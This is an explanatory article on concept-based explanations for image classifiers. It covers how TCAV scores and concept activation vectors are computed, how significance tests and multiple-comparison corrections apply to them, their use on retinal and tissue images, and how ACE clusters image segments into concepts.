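# Patch-based concept extraction and significance testing for image classifier explanations

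## How a classifier, a concept and a significance test are described

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, programs with millions of numbers, called weights, that engineers set by training on labelled pictures. Such a network may label pictures accurately without anyone, including its makers, knowing which features of the pictures the labels depend on.

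In concept-based explanation, researchers cut pictures into patches, which may be square crops or irregular segments (superpixels) whose borders follow edges of colour or intensity. They group patches that produce similar numbers inside the network, so that one group may hold stripes and another wheels, and measure how much each group matters to each label. Because this procedure returns a number even for a meaningless group, researchers also need a statistical test to tell a real effect from chance.

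### From pixels to logits

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) lists the layers of the Inception network, on which researchers tried two of the earliest concept methods. The network's input is a picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The first layer slides 32 small filters over the picture. Each filter is a block of weights three pixels wide and three high. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels resemble the filter's pattern. The output is a grid of 149 by 149 positions with 32 numbers at each.

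Two more operations usually follow, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe for an earlier network. The layer replaces negative sums with zero, and it may keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. The next layer then does the same kind of work on the output of the one before. By the end of Inception's convolutional layers the picture has become a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. The network pools this grid into a single list of 2,048 numbers and forms a weighted sum of the list for each of 1,000 classes. That sum is the class's logit, its raw score. A last formula, the softmax, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities:

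$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \exp(z_i)}$$

where $x$ is the picture and $k$ the class. Researchers who explain a class usually work with its logit, since the probability also moves whenever the logit of some other class does.

A picture's activation at a chosen layer is the vector of numbers the layer produces for it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, flatten the whole grid into one vector, which has 131,072 entries for the 8 by 8 grid above. Other researchers first average over the positions, which leaves 2,048 entries. Either way, a picture becomes a point in a high-dimensional space, and so does a patch once it is resized to the network's input size.

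Choosing a layer cuts the network in two. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write $h$ for the part that turns a picture into its activation and $g$ for the part that turns the activation into the output, so that the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(x) = g_k(h(x)).$$

Concept methods use $h$ to compare patches and $g$ to measure what a change in the activation does to the logit.

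The choice of layer matters because different layers respond to different features. Zeiler and Fergus projected strong activations back into pixels and found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer of their network, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varying poses in the fifth. In late layers, patches with nearby activations therefore tend to look alike to people. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues rely on this in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) when they group segments by distance in activation space, though they acknowledge that patches with similar activations sometimes don't look similar to people.

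### Heatmaps and their gap

The more common kind of explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel of a picture by how much it matters to the label. One method takes the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the logit would change if that pixel's value changed slightly.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces that a network sorted into three age groups, and all three heatmaps highlight the eyes. When the researchers separated the contributions of single channels (a channel is the output of one filter), they traced the youngest label to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest mainly to wrinkles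 and tear sacs. In another example, the heatmap for a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker, marks the black eye and red stripe on the bird's head but doesn't show whether colour or shape made the difference.

People can misread heatmaps even when asked only which part of a picture a network relied on. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a caption written at the bottom, then tested them on pictures without captions to see whether each network depended on the object or the caption. They showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption had been. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The object and caption are in different parts of the picture, so this should have been an easy case for a heatmap. However, the study covered only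 two heatmap techniques and three classes, and another technique might do better.

Grouping patches is meant to show what the network responds to in a highlighted region. A highlighted bird's head, for example, has a colour, a shape and a texture, and any of these could matter. If the other patches with similar activations are all red but vary in shape, colour becomes the better guess. A person still has to make that guess because the network does not name concepts, and Achtibat and colleagues say that labels like "red spot" rest on their own subjective reading of the examples.

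Researchers use "concept" to mean both such a set of patches or example images and the direction in activation space that represents the set. A direction that points from comparison examples towards the concept's examples is called a concept activation vector (CAV).

### Extract, score, test

Fel and colleagues argue that all concept-based methods share two steps, extracting concepts and scoring their importance. Kim and colleagues had earlier added a significance test, which makes a third step.

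A person can supply the concepts, for instance by collecting thirty photographs of striped things, or an algorithm can extract them by grouping patches from pictures of one class.

Scoring gives each pair of a concept and a class a number, called an importance score. One way is to move a picture's activation slightly along the concept's direction and measure the rate at which the class logit changes, called the sensitivity. The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues is the share of the class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. Another way is to remove the concept from the activation and measure how far the logit falls. Different kinds of importance score are on different scales.

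Testing compares the score with what chance would produce. It is needed because, as Kim and colleagues point out, even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV, and every CAV yields a score. Researchers estimate what chance would produce by scoring random concepts, which are sets of unrelated images or patches treated as if they were concepts.

The general scheme of the first two steps has changed little. The method in *ConEx* (2026) still finds a direction for each concept and scores how much the concept contributes to a class, but it also maps where the concept occurs in the image.

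A score can describe one picture, which Ghorbani and colleagues call a local explanation, or a whole class, which they call a global one. A heatmap is local, so to learn what matters for "cat" in general, someone has to look through many cat pictures and form an impression. The TCAV score is global, and De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) object in *Visual-TCAV* that it cannot give the concept's contribution to a particular prediction or show where the concept is in the picture. A global score also averages over pictures that the network may handle in different ways. Fel and colleagues found several groups within the class "zucchini", including pictures of sliced zucchini, of the plant's flower and of the spotted skin. A single score for the concept "slices" describes the first group but gives little information about the flowers.

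Scoring has to be a separate step because a concept can be present in a layer without the network using it for the prediction. Take a toy layer with two numbers, $a_1$ for stripes and $a_2$ for a caption, and a zebra logit of $3a_1 + 0a_2$. Here $a_2$ encodes the caption perfectly, but changing it does not change the logit. Zeiler and Fergus found a milder case in a real network. They slid a grey square over a picture of a car and tracked the activations and the output. The strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel.

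*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines concept detection and attribution separately. Detection establishes whether a layer's activations retain information about the concept, and attribution measures how much the concept contributes to the output. A simple classifier that separates striped from unstriped pictures by their activations, however accurate, is evidence only that the layer retains information about stripes.

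### What a p-value measures

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, the statement that the test is designed to reject. Here it is usually some version of "this concept has no effect on this class". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 random concepts score at least as high for the zebra class as the stripes concept does. The p-value is then about 0.03 under the null hypothesis that stripes are no different from a random concept. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 and call the result significant. Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a false positive.

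In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) present the American Statistical Association's warnings about misreading p-values. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value may also be evidence against another assumption behind the calculation, such as the independence of repeated measurements.

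A significant score need not be large. According to the statement, any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough or the measurement precise enough. This can easily mislead in concept testing, because the analyst often decides how many measurements to make. Kim and colleagues recompute the TCAV score many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random comparison images each time, and test whether the average differs from 0.5. If 500 runs gave an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.002, putting the average nearly nine standard errors from 0.5. If the runs count as independent, this result is significant by any usual threshold, although moving towards the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the pictures. If five runs instead gave an average of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the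 p-value would be about 0.09, and the concept would fail the test despite its much higher score.

### Many concepts, many tests

The 5% threshold limits the chance of a false positive in a single test, but concept studies run many tests. Ghorbani and colleagues began with 25 clusters of segments for each of 100 classes, before discarding unsuitable clusters. Testing 25 concepts for each of 100 classes would take 2,500 tests. If every null hypothesis were true, a 5% threshold would produce about 125 false positives on average. If an analyst published only those 125 results, they would look like discoveries even though all of them were false. For this reason, the American Statistical Association says in its statement that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored.

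The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For $m$ independent tests at threshold $\alpha$, with every null hypothesis true, it equals

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^m.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance of at least one false positive in 10 independent tests of true null hypotheses is 40%, as *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* calculates. Under the same conditions, it is 72% for the 25 concepts of a single class and practically 100% for 2,500 tests.

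The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 2,500 tests it lowers 0.05 to 0.00002, which keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. But the lower threshold also leaves real effects undetected. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* notes that statisticians widely regard the correction as too strict when many tests are correlated. Tests of concepts from one class often are, since several clusters may show nearly the same thing. Establishing a p-value as small as 0.00002 would also require a comparison with about 50,000 random concepts, so 1,000 are not enough.

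Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target, the false discovery rate (FDR). This is the expected share of significant findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. Suppose 500 of the 2,500 concepts have a real effect and the other 2,000 have none. A 5% threshold would declare about 100 of the 2,000 significant. If it also detects 400 of the 500, a fifth of the findings are false. A procedure that holds the FDR at 5% would allow about 20 false findings in a list of 400. When every null hypothesis is true, any finding is false, so the share is either zero or one and the FDR equals the familywise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is smaller, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can detect more real effects.

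The two rates are easy to confuse. Kim and colleagues write that they apply a Bonferroni correction with $m = 2$ "to control the false discovery rate further". Bonferroni controls the familywise error rate, and it limits the FDR only because the FDR is never larger than the familywise error rate. Dividing the threshold by two also corrects for only two tests. At the resulting threshold of 0.025, the 2,500 tests would still give about 62 false positives on average if every null hypothesis were true.

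## Scoring the stripes concept for the zebra class (TCAV)

Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for concepts that a person chooses. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and obtains a score for how stripes affect a class such as "zebra". The analyst does not have to retrain the network, and stripes need not be one of its classes. Later methods replaced the analyst's pictures with patches grouped by an algorithm, but some kept both the TCAV score and its significance test.

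### Finding the stripes direction

The analyst needs a set of concept examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs for comparison. The sets can be small. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The network converts every picture into its activation at the chosen layer, and the analyst trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. This classifier has one weight for each entry of the activation, and it labels an activation $a$ as striped when

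$$w \cdot a + b > 0,$$

where $w$ is the vector of weights and $b$ is a constant. The activations for which the left side is exactly zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane, and $w$ is perpendicular (normal) to it. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the CAV, $v_C$. A step along $v_C$ moves an activation by the shortest route from the random side of the boundary towards the striped side.

Kim and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy on new pictures was high for colours in every layer, while for objects and people it rose towards the output. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical accuracy of 80–95%.

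A CAV with high accuracy may still represent more than stripes. If most of the striped photographs show clothes, the classifier can separate them from random photographs partly by the clothes. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and in a skin-cancer example they found that the choice of comparison images could change a CAV's meaning substantially. Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by using them to rank pictures. When they ranked photographs of stripes by a CAV trained on pictures of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes. The top three neckties ranked by a CAV for "model women" were in pictures of women wearing them. The CAVs evidently carry recognisable content, but the pinstripes also show that a CAV picks up whatever tends to accompany the concept in its example pictures.

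Even with well-chosen pictures, the normal to the boundary can point in a different direction from the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) attribute this to distractors, variations in the activations unrelated to the concept. Take a layer with two numbers, where stripes add (1, 0) to the activation and unrelated variation tends to move both numbers together. A linear classifier can cancel some of this variation by giving the second number a negative weight. If the variation is normally distributed, with variance 2 in each number and covariance 1, the best boundary has a normal proportional to (2, −1), about 27 degrees from (1, 0). Suppose the zebra logit rises by 0.3 per unit of the first number and by 1 per unit of the second. Adding stripes then raises the logit, but a step along the normal lowers it.

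Pahde and colleagues propose using the difference between the two groups' average activations instead, which gives (1, 0) in this example. They tested this on data with known features, such as timestamps they had pasted into skin photographs, and computed each feature's true direction by comparing pictures with and without it. The difference of averages was closer to that direction than the normal was, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three of their datasets. The normal was better at separating the pictures, which is what its training optimises.

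### From gradients to a score

The gradient of the zebra logit is the list of rates at which the logit changes with each entry of the activation. Multiplying it by the CAV, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the sensitivity. Since the logit of class $k$ for picture $x$ is $g_k(h(x))$, the sensitivity to concept $C$ is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \varepsilon v_C) - g_k(h(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

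The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures, $X_k$, for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose a layer has two numbers, the stripes CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the analyst has four zebra pictures.

| Zebra picture | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 | −0.2 |
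| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 | 1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If all four sensitivities were 0.01, the score would be 1, even though stripes would barely change the logit. If they were 5, 5, −0.1 and −0.1, the score would be 0.5, which usually indicates no effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could include magnitude, but they prefer the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

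*Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library Captum, gives code for the zebra example. It uses 50 zebra pictures, 120 striped pictures and two sets of 120 random pictures, and it replaces the plain gradient with an average of gradients along a path to the picture. In three middle layers of GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception, the stripes scores were between 0.98 and 1.

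Many of the published TCAV scores use relative CAVs, which make a narrower comparison. The analyst replaces the random photographs with examples of related concepts, so the stripes classifier might have to separate stripes from dots and meshes. This helps when two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, have similar CAVs. With this method, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that one race concept affected "ping-pong ball" more strongly in layers closer to the output, although neither gender nor race was among the network's classes.

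A concept can have a high relative score without mattering in its own right. When the CAV compares only stripes and dots, swapping the two sets reverses it, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. One of the textures will therefore score at least 0.5 even for a class that depends on neither.

### Testing the score against chance

To test a score against 0.5, Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier again with each fresh set of random photographs but keep the striped photographs fixed. For $n$ runs with average $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$, the statistic of their two-sided t-test is

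$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}.$$

Ten runs with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.10 give $0.12 / 0.032$, or about 3.8. If the runs are independent and the null hypothesis is true, a value at least this far from zero has a probability of about 0.004. This is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.025, so the concept passes the test.

They report that the test removed at least one spurious result, a high score for the "dotted" concept for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. Among the concepts that passed, stripes were consistently the most important.

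The runs differ only in their random photographs, so a small p-value is evidence that the average score would still differ from 0.5 if the analyst drew more random photographs. It does not measure how much the score would change with a different set of striped photographs.

Later studies often compare the concept's scores with scores from random concepts instead of with 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same concept pictures and a different random set. For the control group they train CAVs that separate one random set from another. They then use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have equal variance:

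$$t = \frac{\bar{T}_C - \bar{T}_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2 / n_C + s_R^2 / n_R}},$$

where $C$ stands for the concept and $R$ for the random concepts. They accept a concept if the p-value is below 0.01. The average random score also becomes the value to which they compare every concept score, though they note that it is often very close to 0.5.

The change can reverse a result. Suppose ten random concepts average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The stripes scores from the earlier example average 0.62, only 0.07 higher than the random concepts' average. The statistic falls from 3.8 to about 1.2 and the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.24, so the concept fails the test.

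The random average depends on how the analyst pairs the random sets. Swapping the two sets in a pair turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so the average is 0.5 if the analyst counts every pair in both orders. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) instead compared one fixed random set with other random sets in 20 runs. The pictures in a fixed set share some features by chance, which can push all 20 scores in the same direction.

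Researchers have used the two-sample form with various control groups and thresholds. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) trained 50 random CAVs per layer by giving random labels to 1,000 skin images, and used a threshold of 0.05. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), a patch method, also takes its control group from comparisons between random concepts. *E-TCAV* (2026) still uses 30 CAVs per concept and a two-sided t-test at 0.05.

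The code in Captum's tutorial resembles the two-sample test, but its second sample adds no information. The code trains four classifiers that separate stripes from a random set, then compares their four stripes scores with their four random-set scores. Each classifier's two scores come from a single boundary and mirror each other, as in 1 and 0 or 0.98 and 0.02. According to SciPy's documentation, the function that the code calls treats the samples as independent and assumes equal variances by default. In the example with ten runs, adding the mirrored scores would raise the statistic from 3.8 to 5.4 without any new measurement. The tutorial also includes three classifiers that separate random sets from each other, which could have served as a control group, but the code tests them separately.

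Even with a proper control group, the TCAV t-test can be unreliable. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the test gave false positives for all the concepts it checked, because the test underestimates how much random scores vary. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the official implementation averages the score over several random sets. The analysis in *α-TCAV* (2026) indicates that one run may not be enough, because the variance of the score may not vanish even when the CAV is stable.

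### Networks with a known answer

The most direct way to check an importance score is to test it on a network whose behaviour the researchers already know. Kim and colleagues approximated this with the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers from their heatmap study. In one version of the data, the caption always named the object. In others, they replaced the correct word with a random one in a set share of pictures, such as 30%. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of replaced words, and took each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as a sign of how much it relied on the object.

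One CAV came from photographs of the object, and another came from captions whose surrounding pixels had been shuffled. For cabs, the accuracy test suggested that all four networks used the object more than the caption, and the object's TCAV score was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the object's score rose too. This is good evidence that the score can follow what a network uses, but it covers only four networks and an easy pair of concepts, since a caption and a cucumber have little in common and were unlikely to be entangled.

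Kim and colleagues showed people heatmaps from two of these networks, the one with fully reliable captions and the one with fully random captions. They recruited participants online, and each participant judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and heatmap technique. In each task, the participant saw four pictures with their heatmaps, then rated the importance of the object and of the caption on 10-point scales and their own confidence on a 5-point scale. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings either showed no significant difference or favoured the wrong feature. Whenever one heatmap technique conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so a reader with both would not have known which to trust.

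Kim and colleagues compared participants' reading of heatmaps with the TCAV scores. The participants never saw a TCAV chart, so the study does not show that people understand TCAV scores better than heatmaps.

Rahman and colleagues set a harder test with features that look alike and often occur together. They trained 16 control networks, each to detect one feature, such as blood vessels or pigmentation, in close-up photographs of skin lesions. They matched the training pictures so that six other features hardly differed between pictures with and without the target feature. TCAV passed a control if it ranked that network's feature highest, with a significant difference from random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. They used Welch's test and corrected for seven concepts with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

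Their version of TCAV passed 11 of the 16 controls. It failed all four that used a vision transformer, a network without the usual convolutional layers, and one of the other twelve. The Captum version with default settings failed all three controls they tried it on. A rival method passed all 16. For that method, they used an image generator to change one feature at a time and measured the logit. The feature labels came from another network's predictions, not doctors, but both methods used the same labels.

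They also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn about melanoma. Its largest TCAV effect, the gap between a concept's average score and the random average, was still 0.83 times the typical largest effect in genuine melanoma classifiers, above the limit of 0.25 they had set in advance. They ran TCAV on only one such network, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a network that has learned nothing useful about the class can clearly produce a large TCAV effect.

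Part of the poor result comes from the choice of layer. In two of their three network types, only averaging over positions and a weighted sum follow the last convolutional layer. The logit is then

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \bar{a} + b_k,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over positions and $w_k$ holds the class's weights. The gradient with respect to $\bar{a}$ is $w_k$ for every picture, so the sensitivity is always $w_k \cdot v_C$, and a single run can only score 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues found that 95.8% of the Captum scores had one of these two values. The Inception network ends in the same way. An average score of 0.8 at its last convolutional layer therefore means that 80% of the runs scored 1, not that stripes raised the logit for 80% of the zebra pictures.

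### Eye disease and tumour tissue

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. Doctors grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for specific signs. The signs they associate with grade 4 had high TCAV scores for that grade. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists these signs as scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina or in the vitreous, and new vessels with fibrous tissue. Venous beading, which Kim and colleagues treated as irrelevant to grade 4, had a low score.

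The scores for grade 1 agreed less well with medical practice. Microaneurysms, the expected sign, scored high, but so did a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This fits the network's frequent mistake of classifying grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the network to give the grade 2 sign less weight for grade 1. However, nobody changed the network to see whether the errors would disappear, so the scores only suggest a cause.

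Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, applied TCAV to the same disease with public data. They used 45 pictures with each sign and 20 different sets of 45 without it, and balanced the other signs between the groups to limit entanglement. They computed scores on 50 test pictures per grade and kept only concepts that passed a paired t-test at 0.05. Microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1, which matches the diagnostic criteria. For grade 2, the top concept was a vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with grade 3. In both studies, TCAV gave a high score to a sign of the next grade up. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether this reflects a real error in the networks or entangled CAVs.

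The test spread to other medical fields soon after publication. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) studied a network that separates tumour from normal tissue in microscope images with about 92% accuracy. Pathologists judge such tissue partly by the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, which are measured rather than marked as present or absent. Graziani and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier with a linear regression that predicts a measurement, such as the average area of the nuclei, from the activation. The regression's weight vector, called the regression concept vector, is the direction in which the predicted measurement increases fastest. The sensitivity is again the gradient multiplied by this vector, but here it is the gradient of the tumour probability.

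They also defined a score that includes magnitude:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}.$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the average and standard deviation of the sensitivities. The score is near zero if the layer hardly encodes the measurement or if the sensitivities average close to zero. All scores were divided by the largest absolute value, which puts them between −1 and 1.

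They repeated each calculation 30 times and used a two-tailed t-test with a Bonferroni correction and a significance level of 0.01. The null hypothesis was a mean TCAV score of 0.5 and a mean $Br$ of 0. Contrast, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a $Br$ of 0.25. Correlation, which measures how well one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's, shifted the network's output towards "normal tissue", with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a $Br$ of −1.

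| Measurement of the nuclei | P-value, TCAV score | P-value, $Br$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Correlation | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Angular second moment (uniformity of texture) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity (elongation) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler coefficient (objects minus holes) | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The TCAV score and $Br$ give different results for the Euler coefficient. Graziani and colleagues counted its TCAV score as significant, with a p-value exactly at the threshold, but its $Br$ showed no sign of an effect. Its $R^2$ was unstable and close to zero on average, and they suspected that its vectors were just random directions. Whether the TCAV score is significant also depends on how they applied the correction. If the p-values in the table are uncorrected, a Bonferroni correction for six measurements would lower the threshold to about 0.0017. The TCAV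 scores would then not be significant for the Euler coefficient or for correlation, the measurement with the strongest effect on the network.

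## Clustering image segments from ImageNet classes (ACE)

TCAV can only score concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. If a network recognises basketball games by the players' jerseys, an analyst won't find out until they happen to test jerseys. Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), developed by Ghorbani and colleagues, removes the need to choose concepts by hand. It cuts pictures of one class into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and gives each group a TCAV score.

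"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" sets three requirements for concepts. Meaningfulness requires that an example mean something on its own and that different people see a similar meaning in it. A single pixel fails this requirement, but a segment that shows a texture or part of an object can meet it. Coherency requires that a concept's examples look alike and differ from the examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept's presence be necessary for correct predictions of the class.

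ACE automates the work of finding concepts, which a person could do by hand. It segments images to try to get meaningful pieces, then clusters similar pieces to form coherent concepts. It also removes outliers, discarding segments that are meaningless or unlike the rest. ACE measures a concept's importance with the TCAV score, which doesn't test whether the network needs the concept. For example, sensitivity to grass might be positive for every zebra picture even if the network would still recognise every zebra without any grass.

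### From 50 pictures to 25 clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to an Inception-V3 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 100 classes at random and used 50 pictures from each.

They cut each picture into segments with simple linear iterative clustering (SLIC). The algorithm places $K$ centres at even intervals over the picture and assigns every pixel to the closest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the borders settle. Closeness depends on colour as well as position:

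$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2 \left(\frac{d_s}{r}\right)^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour between the pixel and the centre, $d_s$ is the distance between them in the image, $r$ is the initial spacing of the centres, and $m$ is a weight that the analyst sets. A small $m$ makes segment borders follow colour edges closely, while a large $m$ makes segments compact. SLIC compares each pixel only with nearby centres, which *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* describes as one of its key features.

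Ghorbani and colleagues ran SLIC three times on each picture, with $K$ set to 15, 50 and 80, to capture whole objects, parts of objects, and textures. In a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the average segment has the area of a square about 77, 42 or 33 pixels wide. The three runs give up to 145 segments per picture, or 7,250 per class. In *Automating interpretability*, an earlier version of the paper, Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim (2019) add that they removed near-duplicates by Jaccard similarity, which is the area two segments share divided by the area they cover together.

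ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size and fills the space around its irregular outline with grey. The resizing does not preserve the segment's proportions. For example, a strip of lettering 60 pixels wide and 30 high becomes five times as wide and ten times as high, so the letters look stretched.

They then computed each segment's activation at a late layer, "mixed_8", which gave the best compromise between comparing textures and comparing objects among the layers they examined. Two more blocks of filters lie between this layer and the final pooling, so a single run's TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1, whereas at the last convolutional layer it can only be 0 or 1.

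The clustering algorithm, k-means, works much like SLIC but on activations instead of pixels. It looks for 25 centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{25}$ that make the total squared distance from the segments to their centres as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{25} \sum_{i \in G_j} \lVert a_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of segment $i$ and $G_j$ is the group of segments closest to centre $j$. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that choose the number of clusters themselves. One of them typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge, and k-means gave the best results.

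K-means assigns every segment to a cluster, including segments that resemble nothing else. Asphalt appears in almost every police van picture and forms its own cluster, but a piece of grass from a single picture is also assigned to a cluster. To remove such pieces, Ghorbani and colleagues kept only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments. The rule doesn't limit how far those 40 can be from the centre, so a loose cluster can still contain dissimilar segments.

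ACE also discarded whole clusters that were too small or came from too few images. The earlier version of the paper lists three ways for a cluster to qualify, each with an example from the basketball class.

| Segments in the cluster | Share of the 50 pictures they come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | More than 50% | The ball |
| More than 40 | 25% to 50% | Hands |
| More than 80 | More than 10% | The crowd |

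These sizes must refer to clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments. If 7,250 segments fall into 25 clusters, the average cluster has 290. Most clusters are therefore large enough, and the filter mainly removes those that come from only a few images.

ACE uses the segments in each remaining cluster as concept examples for TCAV, in place of photographs collected by a person. In the earlier version, Ghorbani and colleagues computed the scores on new pictures of the class rather than the 50 that had supplied the segments. ACE then ranks the clusters by TCAV score. For the police van class, the tyre and the police logo were among the top four.

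Other importance scores could replace TCAV in the last step, and an analyst can also change how the CAVs are computed. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the usual linear classifier with a faster calculation and reports, from a visual comparison of the most salient concepts, that this calculation is suitable for ACE. Analysts can also change the settings. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool, keeps the 50 pictures and the three resolutions but clusters activations from the layer "mixed4c" into only 10 concepts. Two analysts who explain the same class with ACE may therefore get different lists of concepts, and k-means does not determine the right number of clusters.

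### Asking people about the clusters

Thirty people took an odd-one-out test of coherency. Each question showed six images, one of which belonged to a different concept from the rest. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions correctly (14.9 out of 15 on average) and 97% of the hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15), compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

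This is good evidence that the segments in a cluster usually look alike to people, but not that ACE's concepts are more coherent than hand-labelled ones, because both results are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate them. How hard a question is also depends on the odd image. A piece of sky is easy to spot among five wheels, but a piece of calm sea might be harder to spot among five pieces of wavy sea.

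Coherency also requires concepts to differ from one another. In the earlier version, Ghorbani and colleagues showed three separate clusters of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny) with similarly high TCAV scores. They left open whether the network represents the three differently or whether ACE should have merged them. They also found a few clusters that made little sense to people, though none was among the five highest-scoring concepts of any class.

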